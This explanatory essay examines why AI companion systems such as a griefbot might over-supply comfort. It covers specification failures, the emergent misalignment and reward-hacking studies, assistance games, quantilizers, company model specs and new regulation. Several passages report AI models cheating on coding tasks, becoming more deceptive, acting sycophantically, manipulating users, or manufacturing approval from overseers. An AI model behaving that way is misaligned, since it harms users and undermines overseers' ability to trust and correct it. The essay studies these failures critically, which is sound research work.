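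If the nurse came back and found the widower miserable, she would give a lower rating, but the software would carry on as before. The company can use the score to tell the two failures apart. With a bad proxy, the score stays high as he gets worse, whereas with a mislearned goal it drops, provided someone is still collecting it. Rewriting the objective would not fix a mislearned goal, because the objective was already right. The company would have to retrain the software on people who are harmed by more conversation.

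If a seller charges by the hour and builds software to keep users coming back, the software is working as intended when it does so. The seller would act on users' distress if they seemed about to cancel, and might ignore it if it made them call more often. An engineer could fix the software's objective in an afternoon, but the seller could change it back the next day. A lasting correction would have to come from a court, a regulator or pricing that doesn't reward longer use.

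A malevolent system would take a person's distress as a sign of success. Better information about the person's welfare helps to correct a badly chosen objective, but it would make a malevolent system more dangerous by showing it exactly what hurts them, so somebody would have to take away the system's control.

| What keeps him with the replica | Aim | Response to visible distress | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
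| Bad proxy | A high calmness score | Changes course only if the score falls | A better objective |
| Mislearned goal | Longer conversations | Carries on while the nurse's ratings fall | Retraining on cases where longer conversations do harm |
| Seller | Money from his return | Acts if the distress threatens income | Law, liability or different pricing |
| Malevolent system | His suffering | Does more of whatever caused it | Loss of control over him |

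His timetable alone would not show whether his software was maximising his comfort or malevolently minimising his welfare. In the earlier model of his week, his welfare is 17.9 with no replica and 8.9, its lowest value, with 20 hours of it, so both systems would choose 20 hours. They would behave differently for the man with few friends and no family nearby, whose welfare is 4.5 without the replica and 8.9 with 20 hours. The comfort-maximiser would still give him 20 hours, but the malevolent system would take the replica away. If the malevolent system could also choose what the replica said, it could do far more harm, for example by making his wife's voice blame him for her death.

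Research on malevolence has mostly concerned people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They worry about what such people could do with advanced technology, including AI. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the traits as narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, and mentions better ways of measuring them as one proposed response.

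Of the four traits, sadism comes closest to malevolence as defined here. A Machiavellian seller exploits the widower but would be just as willing to sell him something that did him good. Althaus and Baumann propose reducing the influence of dangerous people, which would not help in a house where everybody means well. A better wristband, in turn, would not restrain a sadist. The two problems are still connected, because a sadist who gained control of the children's system could use it to cause harm just by changing its objective.

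### Would a capable AI know what people meant?

Many people first react to stories like the widower's by objecting that no intelligent machine would be so stupid. They argue that if the software can imitate a dead woman's conversation, it can surely work out that his children did not mean this.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives the most combative version of this argument. The nanny is an AI that people program to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks the story contradicts itself because it requires an AI that is clever enough to be unstoppable but also believes benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed making humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in bottles.

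The paper supports this by arguing that a capable AI would know that its concepts are vague, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to stop reasoning before it has considered everything. It would therefore know that it can reach absurd conclusions, and when its programmers protest that the drip is one, it ought to treat the protest as evidence of a mistake. The nanny can go ahead with the drip only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". That doctrine contradicts the AI's knowledge that it is fallible, and Loosemore expects an AI built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

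He also thinks the stories assume an obsolete design, in which a machine derives its actions from explicit statements of its goals. He prefers systems that balance many weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal can determine the system's behaviour. He says the roughly seven billion people alive are working examples of this design, and that the goal-statement design has no working examples.

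Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had already answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that an AI might know what we meant and not care. Intelligence gives a system an accurate picture of the world, including what its makers intended, but the system uses that picture to pursue whatever objective it has. Its makers have to write that objective at the start, when they don't fully understand human values. They could tell it to adopt better values once it is clever enough to find them, but they would have to build in that instruction too, along with a test of what counts as better. If the test is slightly wrong, the system will still apply it after becoming cleverer.

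*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's paper, applies this to the nanny. One participant describes Yudkowsky's view as being that the AI hears the protests, believes them and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It puts people on the drip anyway, without needing to think itself infallible, because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want.

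This reply seems right about the children's system. Loosemore treats the nanny's plan as a false belief that evidence should correct. But the software in the widower's house has no false belief about what his children meant. It correctly predicts that the replica will lower his pulse, and a recording of his daughter saying "this isn't what we wanted" would not change that prediction.

People are in a similar position towards evolution, which shaped sexual desire because it led to children. They can understand this and still use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born carrying one of their chromosomes. This is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children, but only 51 per cent of more than 1,500 people said yes. When the price was $10,000, the share fell to 30 per cent. They describe the poll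 in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and advise readers not to take it too seriously. Some people may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer.

Loosemore's argument about safeguards is stronger. Designers could add code that makes the AI consult its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky objected that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this before consulting them, when the code requires it to consult them first.

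The answer depends on how designers build the check. If approval is one more quantity to maximise, the AI has a reason to manufacture it, just as the widower's system manufactures calm. If the software cannot start the replica until his daughter agrees, that requirement gives her some protection. The AI could still try to persuade her, and it would choose which facts she saw, so the protection depends on how well informed she is. But that is a more limited problem than the one in Yudkowsky's example.

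Modern chatbots are neural networks, closer to the design Loosemore favoured than to the one he attacked. They have not turned out to be literal-minded, but they still have the problem. An OpenAI update in 2025 made a model sycophantic, even though the model could presumably have explained what was wrong with flattery.

### Whether understanding values solves part of the problem

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But Barnett thinks they used to describe two difficulties: writing down a function that scores outcomes about as well as a person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He thinks they now emphasise only the second. He argues that GPT-4, then the leading language model, had made such a function much easier to obtain.

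In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this fairly realistic as fictional AI goes. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail in that way, because GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant. It mattered to him that these judgements appeared in the model's answers, because designers cannot use knowledge that they cannot get out of an AI. He argued that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI must learn them from data, because nobody could write them out by hand.

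On Barnett's reading of Bensinger's slogan, the AI isn't disobedient. It cares a great deal about the objective its makers gave it, but not about the intention behind that objective. The wristband has the same problem. The children could now replace it with a language model that reads a summary of their father's week and judges how he is doing. Unlike the wristband, the model would probably detect that he had stopped seeing his friends.

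Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, getting values into an AI's predictions is easy compared with getting them into its preferences. The complexity of values makes the second task harder because there are more ways for the preferences to come out slightly wrong. Another participant observed that a short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what is good, yet nobody thinks this would solve much of the problem.

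The telephone comparison is a little unfair, because a language model can judge thousands of weeks an hour and a stranger cannot. Soares raised a better objection, that sensible answers to moral questions do not identify something a powerful system could safely push to an extreme. A judge who is reliable about ordinary evenings may be unreliable about evenings that software has designed to please the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found much the same on a small scale in their experiments with reward models, where language models trained to score well with one program eventually scored worse with another.

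When asked what models would remain unable to do, Soares predicted that a model trained only on text up to 1990 would not independently invent the cleverer proposals for what a superintelligence should aim at. This prediction would test originality more than knowledge of values, and Soares conceded that it was only indirectly relevant to the point.

Barnett seems right that designers now have far better material for an objective than Mickey Mouse had. This should prevent many crude failures, including the original one in the widower's house. But Barnett says that it does not make an AI care about the result. It also does not make a company choose the better objective when thumbs-up ratings are cheaper to collect.

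### Goals that only look like happiness

Soares's essay describes two AIs that behave the same way in training. Both tell jokes, bring flowers and listen to people's troubles. One aims at happiness, but its concept of happiness matches ours in ordinary situations but not in extreme ones. Once it is powerful, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and fills them with opiates. The other has a collection of goals other than happiness, such as getting energy and memory, which together happened to produce kind behaviour in training. Once it is powerful, it spends the universe's resources mostly on those goals.

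Designers needed to give the opiate AI a concept of happiness that held up in extreme cases, whereas they needed to make the AI with other goals care about one particular thing at all. Soares dislikes the word "misgeneralisation" for either failure, especially the second. A primate that becomes clever and invents condoms has not misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, because it never had one.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that an AI rewarded for making people happy does well by that reward when it supplies opiates, so the designers had specified the wrong reward. Another thought both AIs had acquired the wrong goal. But the distinction matters for over-supply. The opiate AI can give people too much because it keeps supplying what it mistakes for happiness. The AI with other goals would have no reason to keep the widower company once his contentment stopped being useful, so he would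 be more likely to lose the replica than to get more of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an example closer to today's products. A fictional company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight and retain its users. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises four versions of what Mink does after it becomes superintelligent:

- In a version the book calls unrealistically simple, Mink cages people and makes them chat all day while expressing constant delight.
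- With one minor complication, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs that are always engaged.
- With a modest complication, strings of nonsense activate its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, and it spends eternity receiving them.
- With a big complication, it turns out to prefer angry partners.

The caged users are harmed by a bad proxy, while the other versions involve goals that training produced by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think these accidental goals are the realistic part. In their supplement, they compare training an AI to be helpful with training one to paint a barn red. The barn-painting AI might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would lead it to paint the barn.

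Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the chapter spends over 1,400 words on Mink and offers effectively no research. They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution can change behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. Someone raised among people who all consider lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

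Another part of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, cites cases including the sycophantic ChatGPT update, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, and rare. They add that it is logically possible that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned, but nobody should believe it without evidence.

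For the widower, it hardly matters whether the AI's drive is alien. Flattery is a human vice, and a flatterer with perfect patience could still do him a lot of harm. Barnett and colleagues list sycophancy among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already show it. This gives the first Mink story some support, at least as an exaggeration of a known failure. The nonsense strings and the preference for anger are supported mainly by analogy.

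### Where the line blurs

An indifferent system may also hurt someone on purpose, as a means to another goal. Take the version of the widower's software that supplies whatever he asks for most. If he asks for the replica on five evenings in ten, but on eight in ten after hearing the song from his wedding, playing the song serves the software's objective, even if it leaves him in tears. The software would then be using his sadness to get more requests. Although this software and a malevolent system would feel the same to him, the software would stop if his children no longer judged it by the number of requests, and a malevolent system would not.

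Mink's preference for angry partners is even closer to malevolence. Mink wants people to be in a state they hate, and a better strategy would not lead it to leave them alone. But it is not quite malevolent by the definition used here, because it values their anger rather than the harm that anger does them.

Experiments have also blurred the distinction between this failure and malice by producing hostile behaviour from a narrow fault. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that such a model begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of responses to eight questions they had selected, and in 6 per cent of responses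 to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

In one comparison from that work, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broader hostility disappeared. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. A plausible explanation is that the examples without a stated reason taught the model to act like someone who would plant security holes, and such a person might well behave badly in other ways.

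The 2026 paper supports something like this. It reports that harmful training in four unrelated subjects drew on the same pattern of internal activity, which was in the model before any of that training. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. On this account, the narrow fault brought out a hostile character that was already available in the model.

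Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model trained on programming tasks where it learned to cheat also became more deceptive in other situations. Telling the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented this, much as saying the flawed code was for a security course had done.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment may not be a single condition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found it broad but uneven across test questions. The models' internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models trained on 13 sets of data, and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. It argues that two models with the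 same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

These results matter for over-supply because a system that learns to exploit a flawed score also learns to do something its makers would object to. If the replica learned to keep the widower talking by making him feel guilty about leaving, it might also begin to manipulate him about his money or his daughter. It is an open question whether training companion products on engagement has this effect. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings behaved well towards most of those users, which suggests that manipulation can also remain narrow.

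The experiments also don't establish that the models wanted anyone to suffer. Some of the models' answers were ones a malicious person might give, but most were acceptable. A system that controlled the widower's house could still hurt him by acting out a malicious character, whether or not it wanted him to suffer.

### Who is to blame

A faulty boiler has no intentions, and the landlord who leaves it in a flat wishes the tenants no harm. He can still be at fault, depending on what he knew, what he could easily have checked and what he did after the first complaint.

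The same questions apply to the widower's system. His children chose a poor score, but they had only one father to watch and a chart that looked reassuring. A company selling the system to thousands of homes would have records of how often people told the replica to stop and how soon the software restarted it. One such evening might be an oversight, but after a thousand the company could no longer say that it had not foreseen the problem, even if no employee had ever wanted a customer to be unhappy.

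Blame also varies with the kind of failure. A company that trained its software on a nurse's honest ratings took more care than one that used a wristband, though the first company should have run a longer trial. The seller who charges by the hour chose the outcome, or at least chose to profit from it. A sadist who misused the system would bear most of the blame, and a maker who had left it easy to misuse would bear some.

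Courts may soon have to consider such questions. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

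*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a "reckless pursuit of profit". These are allegations rather than findings.

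Iowa's suit describes ChatGPT as if it were malicious, saying it pretends to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable, and the state's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called it a "fake friend". But the suit is against OpenAI, and it doesn't depend on ChatGPT having wished anyone harm. The states accuse OpenAI of acting like the seller in the example of the widower's house. OpenAI's published account of its sycophantic update reads more like a description of a bad proxy. Both accounts could be true, of different decisions, and a company can be responsible for either kind of decision.

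OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day.

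An average that low is reassuring about most teenagers, but a small number could still be spending several hours a day on ChatGPT. If 97 in every 100 used it for ten minutes and the other three for two hours, the average would be 13.3 minutes. OpenAI can know how many heavy users there are. Its responsibility would depend more on what it knew about them, and what it did once it knew, than on anything ChatGPT was aiming at.

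## What could make an AI give people enough and no more?

A company that finds a few customers spending hours a day with its chatbot could train the software towards a better measure, design it to treat the measure as uncertain, make it optimise the measure less aggressively, or limit what it offers. Any of these could have changed the widower's evenings, but most would have worked better before he grew attached to the replica.

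### Asking people later

The widower pressed the thumbs-up button on Friday, before he missed Sunday's lunch. His rating was partly a prediction, and the chatbot's soothing reply had influenced it. Kaiqu Liang, Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues at Princeton argue in *RLHS* (2025) that a chatbot trained on immediate ratings can score well by giving advice that works out, or just by making people expect that it will.

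Their solution is to show raters the consequences of a reply before asking them to rate it. Real consequences can take months to appear, so the method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a language model write a plausible account of them instead. For the widower, the account might describe his daughter eating alone and gradually inviting him less often. The rater then compares the gentle reply with the frank one, and the developer trains the chatbot on such comparisons in the usual way.

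Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. When trained on immediate ratings, the shopping chatbot learned to please customers by misleading them about the products. Training on hindsight ratings made this much less common. In an online study, people achieved their goals more often with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it, even though its training had used only simulated consequences.

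A shopper finds out within days that a television lacks a feature, but the harm to the widower takes a year to appear. To catch it, the simulator would have to predict that skipping lunches leads to fewer invitations. If its predictions were as optimistic as the chatbot's, the hindsight ratings would repeat the original mistake.

Later judgements can also be wrong. The widower who spent 15 years with the replica regretted nothing, so he would reward the software in his hindsight ratings. In the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied, people gave lower ratings to conversations they regretted, but not to ones that left them with a false belief. Hindsight training should therefore work best for harms that people eventually recognise.

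### Measuring more of a life

Another option is to measure more than satisfaction. Researchers who study flourishing, meaning a life going well in every respect, often use six areas set out by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging AI systems by such measures instead of by engagement or revenue.

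An average over six areas could still hide the widower's problem. If the replica raised his happiness from 5 to 9 out of 10 while his relationships fell from 8 to 4, his average would not change. Ruan and colleagues therefore want safeguards that stop a gain in one area from cancelling a serious loss in another. They would also compare each outcome with what would have happened without the AI, and count what people gave up, which for the widower would include the garden and his daughter's visits.

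Ruan and colleagues don't think their framework is ready to serve as a reward function. Nobody has tested it in a field trial, and its weights have no empirical basis yet. Even a well-tested questionnaire would become a proxy once software was trained to raise its scores. The widower, for example, would probably rate his relationships more highly because of the false calls in his daughter's voice. Ruan and colleagues would combine such answers with records of behaviour, and his daughter's phone records would show that she hadn't made the calls.

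A flourishing measure is probably safer as a check than as a target. The company could train its software on something else, survey users every few months and investigate when any area of flourishing declined. The measure would stay useful for longer, though it would still become less useful if the company kept releasing whichever version did best on the survey.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to go further and make flourishing a technical goal. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe most current safety work as negative alignment, which steers models away from known harms such as weapons advice or sycophancy. That leaves a wide range of behaviour that is "not-unsafe" but does little good. Telling the widower every week to be gentle with himself would be an example.

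Laukkonen and colleagues think that training models towards flourishing might prevent sycophancy and similar faults together, instead of one at a time after each has hurt someone. They argue largely by analogy with psychology, which long concentrated on illness and later found that building people's strengths could also reduce their symptoms. The analogy makes the idea worth testing, but it is still a research programme. They also warn against having an AI maximise wellbeing, which is sensible given what happens to the widower when software maximises his comfort.

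### Software that is unsure of its aim

The children's software optimises only its score. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an alternative, now called an assistance game, in which the person and the AI both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The AI assigns a probability to each of several possibilities and revises these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

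The widower's earlier numbers show why doubt can help. In one possibility, only comfort counts, so his welfare is 2√x, where x is his weekly hours with the replica. In the other, the full formula is right and his welfare is 2√x + 4√(20 − x). If the AI gives the full formula a probability of p, it expects his welfare to be

2√x + 4p√(20 − x)

and the best number of hours is x = 20/(1 + 4p²).

| Probability given to the full formula | Hours the AI chooses | His true welfare |
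|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 19.0 |
| 0.75 | 6.2 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 20.0 |

At even odds, the AI chooses 10 hours instead of 20, and he is only slightly worse off than at his best. He ends up better off than he was without the replica as long as the AI gives the full formula a probability above 3/8. Doubt helps this much because the last few hours with the replica add so little comfort that even a modest chance that they harm him outweighs it.

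The AI can also ask him whether he would like less time with the replica. Suppose his answer matches the true formula nine times in ten. If he says "less", the probability that the full formula is true rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the AI cuts his time to 4.7 hours.

Once he is attached, he may say "more" nine times in ten whichever formula is true. An AI that knew this would learn nothing from his answer and stay at 10 hours. If it trusted his answer instead, it would lower the probability to 0.1 and give him 19.2 hours. This would follow his stated wishes but leave him much worse off than if the AI had never asked.

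*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, uses this kind of doubt to explain why an AI might let people switch it off. Suppose the software is deciding whether to start the replica one evening. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this would do the widower 4 units of good and a 30 per cent chance that it would do him 6 units of harm. Starting it without asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If he knows which case is true, letting him decide is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, because he will refuse when the replica would harm him. The software therefore does best by leaving the decision to him, and it has no reason to restart the replica after he has told it to stop.

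This argument depends on him judging well. If he accepts the replica every time, asking him is worth 1, the same as not asking, and any small drawback to asking would push the software towards going ahead on its own. The argument also depends on what the software considers possible. If its designers gave the full formula a probability of zero, no answer could raise it.

Most of the evidence consists of proofs and small simulations. In one of the larger tests, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design, and it reduced the number of actions people needed. A builder's plan stays the same while the assistant works on it, as the standard assistance game assumes, but the widower's wants may change because of the help he gets.

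### Pushing less hard

An imperfect score does less damage if the software doesn't try to maximise it. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The children could tell the software to achieve a comfort score of at least 4. The widower reaches that score at four hours, which is also when his welfare peaks.

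Twenty hours would also qualify, with a comfort score of 8.9. The children would have to add that the software should use as little of his time as possible, and somebody would have to know that 4 was the right target, which the comfort score doesn't show.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a more careful method called a quantilizer. Designers start with a collection of ordinary actions, such as the ways people like the widower usually spend an evening. The software ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, which might be the best-scoring tenth.

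Any action is then at most 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary life, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary amount. If one ordinary evening in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the software that picks from the top tenth (q = 1/10) will choose such an evening at most one time in 100. This limit holds without anyone having to list or measure the possible harms, which helps when the harm comes from something the designers left out of the score.

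Picking the best of n answers has a similar limit, since it makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. The experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton support keeping n moderate, although another program, rather than a person, judged the answers.

A quantilizer can still over-supply by repetition. Suppose the widower, left to himself, would talk to the replica on one evening in five, at random, and these would be his calmest evenings. Software that picked each evening from the calmest fifth would choose the replica every night. Left to himself, he would talk to it on all seven evenings of a week only one time in 78,125. The software stays within its limit each evening, because it makes talking to the replica no more than five times as likely, but over a week those factors of five multiply.

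If the software picked from the calmest fifth of his ordinary weeks instead, he would talk to the replica on about three evenings a week. He would talk to it on all seven evenings only about once in 15,625 weeks. Since the worst losses build up over months, designers would need to apply the method to whole months or years, for which they have fewer examples. They would also need examples from people who were doing well, because if the examples came from people already attached to a griefbot, 20 hours a week could count as ordinary.

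### Rules that companies write

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles for how their models should treat people who rely on them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it does them real good, as they might return to a trusted friend, rather than out of compulsion. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find other support.

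In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, including when they see it as a companion.

Anthropic's standard is close to reflective preference, which suits the widower's case better than relying on his ratings. But Claude would have to guess what he would endorse, usually knowing only what he tells it. A model can follow both documents in every reply and still contribute to a year of over-supply, because it can't tell from a single reply how he spends the rest of his week. The companies can also rewrite the documents, and a griefbot seller could use an openly available model that neither document covers.

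### Rules that governments write

China has gone furthest in regulating how much companionship AI provides. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures, in force since 15 July, on services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence, according to the full translation published by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

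A separate article bars them from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. This is close to a legal definition of over-supply, though a regulator might have to prove all three parts. The measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and, when a user shows signs of dependence, a pop-up notice that the content comes from an AI.

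Other articles require the service to stop promptly when a user asks, and forbid the provider from obstructing the exit by carrying on the conversation. The widower's software stopped when he told it to but started again within an hour, and it is unclear whether the rule would prohibit that.

China's rules ban virtual relatives and partners for children, and require a parent's consent for those under 14 to use other companion services. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

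The regulator's December 2025 draft, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. The final measures dropped that ban, so an elderly widower could still legally use a service that imitates his wife. They instead require guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt help. The draft also required separate consent before a provider trained a model on any of a user's conversations, while the final measures require it only for sensitive personal information.

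In the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) object that the measures use a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering people's mental state. That would suit griefbots, since a recently bereaved 45-year-old may need more protection than a contented 80-year-old.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only to violations that harm someone's life or health. A fine that size would hardly affect a large company, but regulators can also order a service to close.

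Some companies withdrew their companion features anyway. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that on 15 July ByteDance discontinued the features on its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba did the same on Qianwen. Alibaba closed Qianwen's features at once, while Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, before ByteDance deleted the data. Tencent had removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June.

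These withdrawals suggest that regulation can reduce supply quickly, although companies were already tightening control of their companion services, mainly because of sexual content. It is not clear that users are better off. Several other chatbot services reported an influx of people from Doubao and Qianwen, so some use moved elsewhere. Losing a companion can also hurt. Ruan and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavily dependent users may experience even an update as something like losing a loved one. Most of the griefbot users Li and Lan interviewed had used Doubao, and some of them may have had to move their imitation of a dead relative to another service or lose it.

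New York and California started with warnings and crisis plans. A 2025 New York law requires companion services to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to refer people who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis centre (WSHU, 2025). California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to report annually to the state, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) adds that companies must publish their plan for keeping suicidal content from users, and take extra steps when they know a user is a child.

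Both states went further to protect children in the autumn of 2026. In September, California's governor signed laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Developers will have to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and undergo independent audits.

On 28 October, New York's governor signed a law banning 12 categories of chatbot feature for under-18s from 1 January 2027. The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). A court could order a company to pay damages, shut down its chatbot or destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

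| Place | Main rules for all users | Extra rules for children | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No aim of replacing social contact or inducing dependence; a reminder every two hours; a prompt exit | No virtual relatives or partners; parental consent under 14 for other companions | Fines up to about $30,000; orders to close a service |
| California | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human; a published plan on suicidal content | Break reminders; limits on sexual content; yearly risk assessments and audits | Lawsuits by injured users under SB 243 |
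| New York | A reminder every three hours; referral to crisis centres | From January 2027, no features in 12 banned categories | Up to $25,000 per violation under the children's law |

New York's ban on building dependency addresses over-supply more directly than California's reminders and audits do. It is also unusually broad. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the ban covers most conversational AI, not just products sold as companions, and protects any user whose age the company has not checked. The widower would therefore get the same protection as a child until he proved he was an adult.

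Companies will have to offer several ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need a government document, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that, before the bill became law, the Business Council of New York State objected that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The law could have that effect if companies find it easier to exclude children than to redesign their chatbots.

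Once New York has confirmed the widower's age, it offers him little more than reminders. His twenty hours a week come to just under three hours an evening. If he talks to the replica in one sitting each evening, China's reminder appears once a night, and New York's, which is due every three hours, never appears. Even frequent reminders might do little, since he already knows the replica is software.

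### Who decides how much is enough

Nearly all these remedies can lead an AI to give an adult less than he asks for. If the widower wants eight hours with the replica and the software allows four, the limit imposes a view of how he should live. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for their own good.

The interference can also make people worse off. A four-hour limit is best for the widower, and would raise his welfare from 8.9 to 20.0 if he would otherwise spend 20 hours with the replica. But for the man with few friends and no family nearby, whose formula has a 1 instead of a 4, the same limit would reduce welfare from 8.9 with unlimited supply to 8.0. He would do best with 16 hours.

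Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, objects to the whole project of building an AI that looks after people. Perry argues that the project assumes people are too foolish to run their own lives, and that human values are fixed and could be written down. Perry thinks the values people state depend heavily on their circumstances, and that anyone who claims to understand their own values completely will be surprised by what they do in an unfamiliar situation.

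Perry would rather build tools that help people understand themselves. In one example, Jimmy comes home miserable after a girl doesn't laugh at his jokes, and opens a chatbot that works as a diary. It asks him to name the feeling, recall five or six other times he felt it and look for what they had in common, but it gives no advice. He gradually recognises the thought that he isn't worth people's time as a habit of mind rather than a fact.

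A similar diary might help the widower notice that he feels worse on the days after long evenings with the replica. It would leave the decision to him, though it would not be entirely neutral, because its makers would influence which patterns it pointed out. Perry accepts that trainers would have significant influence.

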